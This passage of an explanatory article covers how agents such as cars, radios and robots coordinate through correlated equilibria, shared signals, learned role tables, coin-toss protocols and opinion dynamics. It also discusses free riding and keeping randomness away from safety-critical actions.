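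A mediator can sometimes improve on a public coin by leaving agents unsure of each other's instructions. Forges and Ray (2024) retell one of Aumann's examples in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review that shares its title with his paper. The example is simplified here by omitting an action that the mediator never recommends. Two agents earn 6 each if both yield and nothing if both push. If only one pushes, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. A public coin that decides who pushes gives each agent 4.5 on average, and independent randomising in equilibrium gives each 4.67.

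Now suppose the mediator picks one of three instructions with equal probability: both yield, only the first agent pushes, or only the second does. An agent told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or push, so it earns 4 on average by obeying and 3.5 by pushing. An agent told to push knows that the other will yield, so it earns 7 by obeying and 6 by yielding. Both agents therefore obey, and each averages 5. This mediator would not help at the junction, because the light already produces the highest possible total.

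### Misread signals and distrust

Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* describes a defective traffic light, where green makes it likely but not certain that the other side has red. Going on green is worthwhile only if the chance that the other car also goes is below 1 in 11. If each car independently misreads the light in 4 per cent of encounters, average earnings fall from 0.5 to 0.08, and at 5 per cent the cars would do better to stay put. A missing signal does much less harm if cars stop when they see no light. Losing 5 per cent of signals then reduces earnings by 5 per cent and causes no crashes, although everybody waits if the light fails completely.

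Agents also have to trust each other to obey a shared signal. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) gave people private recommendations in Chicken, a game similar to the junction. People typically followed the recommendations only if they formed a correlated equilibrium and gave higher payoffs than the ordinary equilibria. According to Forges and Ray, players followed about 75 per cent of good recommendations and 53 per cent of bad ones. Even 75 per cent would be far too low at the junction, because if a quarter of drivers ran red lights, going on green would lose 1.75 on average.

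In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) attributed people's failure to follow recommendations to doubt that the other player would follow theirs. People were reluctant to follow certain recommendations when they played other people, but followed them when they played robots that always did as recommended. This held even when another person received the robot's earnings, so concern about the other player's income does not explain the difference. A designer of machine agents can avoid much of this problem by giving them all the same program, one that always follows recommendations.

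### Learning what a signal means

A traffic light separates cars by showing different colours to the two roads. It would not separate them if both cars saw the same signal, which was the problem for the language models that shared an identifier.

In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, Cigler and Faltings (2014) show how agents can learn to assign roles to any common signal. They call the signal "stupid" because it need not be related to the task. It could be a clock, a radio broadcast or the decimal part of a share price. Their agents are radios competing for channels, but the rule also fits the junction when there are two agents and one channel. Each agent keeps a table with one entry, go or stop, for every value of the signal.

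1. At first, every entry is go.
2. An agent that goes alone keeps that entry.
3. After a clash, each agent changes the entry for the current value to stop with a fixed probability.
4. If an agent stops and finds the channel free, it changes the entry back to go.

The agents therefore still use private randomness, but only until they have settled each value. With a probability of one half in step 3, two agents on average clash twice and see a value come up 2.5 times before they settle it. Cars would crash twice per value, so they would have to learn in simulation.

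Cigler and Faltings prove that the agents reach an efficient correlated equilibrium, in which every channel always has exactly one user. With one channel and one signal value, the average time to reach it grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of agents. More channels or signal values increase this time, but only polynomially.

More signal values also make the result fairer. With one value, chance gives one of two agents permanent priority. With ten, the chance that the same agent wins them all is 1 in 512. Larger groups need many more values to be fair. Cigler and Faltings use a fairness index that equals 1 when all agents have equal shares. For 64 agents on one channel, it exceeds 0.9 only with more than 567 values. In their simulations, learning time grew roughly in proportion to the number of values. If the agents were already numbered from 1 to 64, they could take turns in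 order and have equal shares from the start.

Newcomers and restarts both disturb the arrangement. In simulations with one channel, three quarters of the agents joined one by one after the others had settled. Newcomers that tried to transmit at every signal value ended up with about 4.5 times the throughput of the oldest members. When they started more cautiously, they got only about a fifth as much. Agents that restarted forgot their tables and disrupted the others. With 32 agents and 32 values, throughput fell to the level of simple random transmission, about 37 per cent, when each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of restarting per round. With 160 values, which made the arrangement fairer but harder to repair, a chance of 1 in 10,000 was enough.

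The radios tolerated misread signals much better than the cars would, and their throughput dropped only when each one misread about 10 per cent of the signals. Cigler and Faltings report that Wang and colleagues tried the rule on a real wireless network in 2011, using the transmitted data as the signal, and achieved two to three times the throughput of random access.

*Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) extends the idea beyond channels. Its agents know only the common signal and their own past actions and payoffs, yet they play an efficient coarse correlated equilibrium most of the time. In a coarse equilibrium, an agent does at least as well by following the signal as by always taking any single action, but it might gain by disobeying once it sees a particular recommendation. A designer can commit machines to obey anyway, but people are warier. Forges and Ray describe an experiment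 by Georgalos and colleagues in which fewer than 10 per cent of pairs accepted such an arrangement.

### Talking first

Cars that can exchange messages do not need an outside signal to decide who goes first. They can each draw a random number and share it, and the car with the higher number goes first, as in Diamond Attention. Each car then earns 0.5 on average, but a self-interested car would always announce the highest possible number instead of the one it drew.

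To prevent this, both cars can announce heads or tails at the same moment. The car on the main road goes if the announcements match, and the other goes if they differ. As long as one car tosses a fair coin, the other cannot influence the odds. The method fails if a car can hear the other's announcement before making its own. Forges and Ray cite proofs by Imre Bárány and Elchanan Ben-Porath that, under suitable conditions, direct conversation can replace the mediator in any correlated equilibrium.

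Conversation takes time, and the language-model philosophers needed three rounds of it before each step. It can also use up the resource the agents are trying to share. Cigler and Faltings note that message-based methods can fill nearly all of a radio channel's capacity, but that sending the messages offsets part of the gain. A central planner can do better still, as it did for the warehouse robots, but it needs information from every agent.

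### Reading the other car's movements

Cars from different companies may share neither a priority rule nor a way to communicate. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for two such agents. Each keeps every acceptable outcome open and settles on one only as it sees what the other is doing.

The method has two main layers. In the lower layer, each car keeps a number called its opinion, for example positive for going first and negative for giving way. Each car estimates the other's opinion from how the other moves, then shifts its own in the opposite direction. After a short interval, the upper layer picks the action that matches the opinion's sign. In the simplest example, car 1's opinion *z*₁ changes at the rate −3*z*₁ + 3 tanh(3(*z*₁ − *z*₂)), and car 2 follows the same formula with the subscripts swapped. The function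 tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A small gap between the opinions grows about three-million-fold per unit of time, until one opinion settles near 1 and the other near −1.

But if the opinions are exactly equal, the tanh term is zero and both return to neutral and stay there, so Angluin's argument about identical processors still applies. Qi and colleagues' method amplifies a difference that must come from elsewhere, such as sensor error. When they tested two cars with the same program, they drew each car's initial leaning at random, which is private randomness, though the cars need very little of it.

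In a simulation, two cars had to swap places in a narrow corridor, with 100 runs per pairing. Cars with fixed plans succeeded in every run if their plans were compatible and in none if they weren't. A rule that gave priority to the car nearer the bottleneck worked in 76 per cent of runs when both cars used it. It failed when they were almost equally near and judged the situation differently. Against cars with fixed plans, the rule worked in 48 to 65 per cent of runs. The opinion-guided cars succeeded in every run against every opponent.

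In another simulation, two robot arms sorted cubes across a shared table. They finished in all 20 trials with the new method, in 11 when one arm always had priority, and in 3 with no coordination. Under fixed priority, a delay to the arm with priority could stall the whole task because the other arm kept waiting for it.

Qi and colleagues did not test random waiting, so their results do not show that their method outperforms it. The guarantee covers two agents choosing between two options, and both must be willing to accept one of the agreed outcomes. With more than two agents, the opinions may not settle into compatible roles.

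### Would self-interested agents supply the noise?

If both cars at the junction go with probability 1/22, either can gain by going more often. If one always goes, it gets 0.5 on average, while the other loses 0.45. At 1/11, neither car can gain by going more often, but going and stopping then have the same average payoff, so a car has no particular reason to keep randomising at that rate. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, interprets random strategies as the players' uncertainty about each other rather than as deliberate randomising.

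When a group is in a bad equilibrium, an agent that deviates takes the loss, while everybody benefits if the group escapes. Exploration has the same problem, since if two gamblers can see each other's results, one can leave the other to test the worse-looking slot machine. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) measures the free rider's advantage by regret, the amount an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. The regret of an agent that explores by a standard rule keeps growing slowly, but a free rider who watches that agent can keep its own regret below a fixed limit. The paper also describes a model by Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris in which free riding draws agents to the safe option, although one agent's risky choices could help everybody learn faster.

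Free riding is not always worthwhile. Suppose the ten stag hunters are all hunting hare for a payoff of 1 per partner, and each of the others deviates 5 per cent of the time. An agent that tries stag loses about 7 on average and has a 6 per cent chance of completing the group of three needed to escape. Escape would raise its earnings from 9 to 36 per round, so the attempt is worthwhile if the agent expects to play for more than about six further rounds. If nobody else ever deviates, it loses 9 and cannot trigger an escape. In a group of 100, which needs 25 simultaneous deviations, an agent whose partners deviate 5 per cent of the time would complete the required number less than once in ten billion rounds.

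The problem largely disappears when one designer controls all the agents and can program them to accept temporary losses. A designer who knows which equilibrium is better can have all the agents switch to it at once, without using randomness.

A designer who controls only a few agents can still make those few deviate. If three of the ten hunters always hunt stag, the other seven join them in the next round. Twenty-five committed hunters would be enough in the group of 100. Agents that deviate at random, like the bots in the colouring game, are more useful when the designer does not know which change would help.

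An agent can also use commitment selfishly. Cigler and Faltings describe a "bully" that keeps using a resource until the others give up, and suggest charging for access as a remedy. At the junction, the car that goes could pay 0.5 to the one that stops. Each car would then end up with 0.5, so neither would gain by bullying.

Payment can also encourage deviation. If somebody guaranteed every stag hunter at least 10 per round, hunting stag would always earn more than the 9 each agent gets when everybody hunts hare. Once everybody hunted stag, each would earn 36, and the guarantor would owe nothing. The agents would have to believe the promise, and the guarantor would need to check that they had hunted stag.

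Rewards can also lead agents to spread out. *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players* (2018) studies searchers who look for a prize in boxes and earn a reward only if they find it alone. In every equilibrium, the group is at least as likely to find the prize as it would be if all the searchers followed the same strategy, random or not. For example, if two searchers each open one of two equally likely boxes, they always find the prize when they choose different boxes, but following the same strategy succeeds at most 75 per cent of the time.

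### When a random action can injure someone

An agent that acts randomly is harder for others to respond to. If one car always stops at the junction, the other can go and earn 1. If the first car stops only 21 times out of 22, the second earns just 0.5 on average by going, because it crashes in one encounter out of 22. A pedestrian crossing the road has the same problem with a car that usually gives way.

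Private randomness also becomes less useful as crashes get worse. In Roth's version of the game, the payoff from a crash is −100 instead of −10. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver goes once in 101 encounters on average, and both stop about 98 per cent of the time. A traffic light or a fixed priority still lets one car through every time, if drivers almost always obey it.

Qi and colleagues object to using random disturbances to escape deadlock because such disturbances may break safety constraints and do not guarantee a solution. Their own method depends on predictable movement, since each car infers the other's intention from its speed and direction, so a random swerve could also mislead the other car.

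Designers can keep the randomness out of the dangerous part of the decision. Two cars can exchange random numbers before either enters the junction, and any car that receives no number stays put. A robot arm working beside a person can choose at random between two shelves, but only after a safety check has ruled out any movement that might hit the person.
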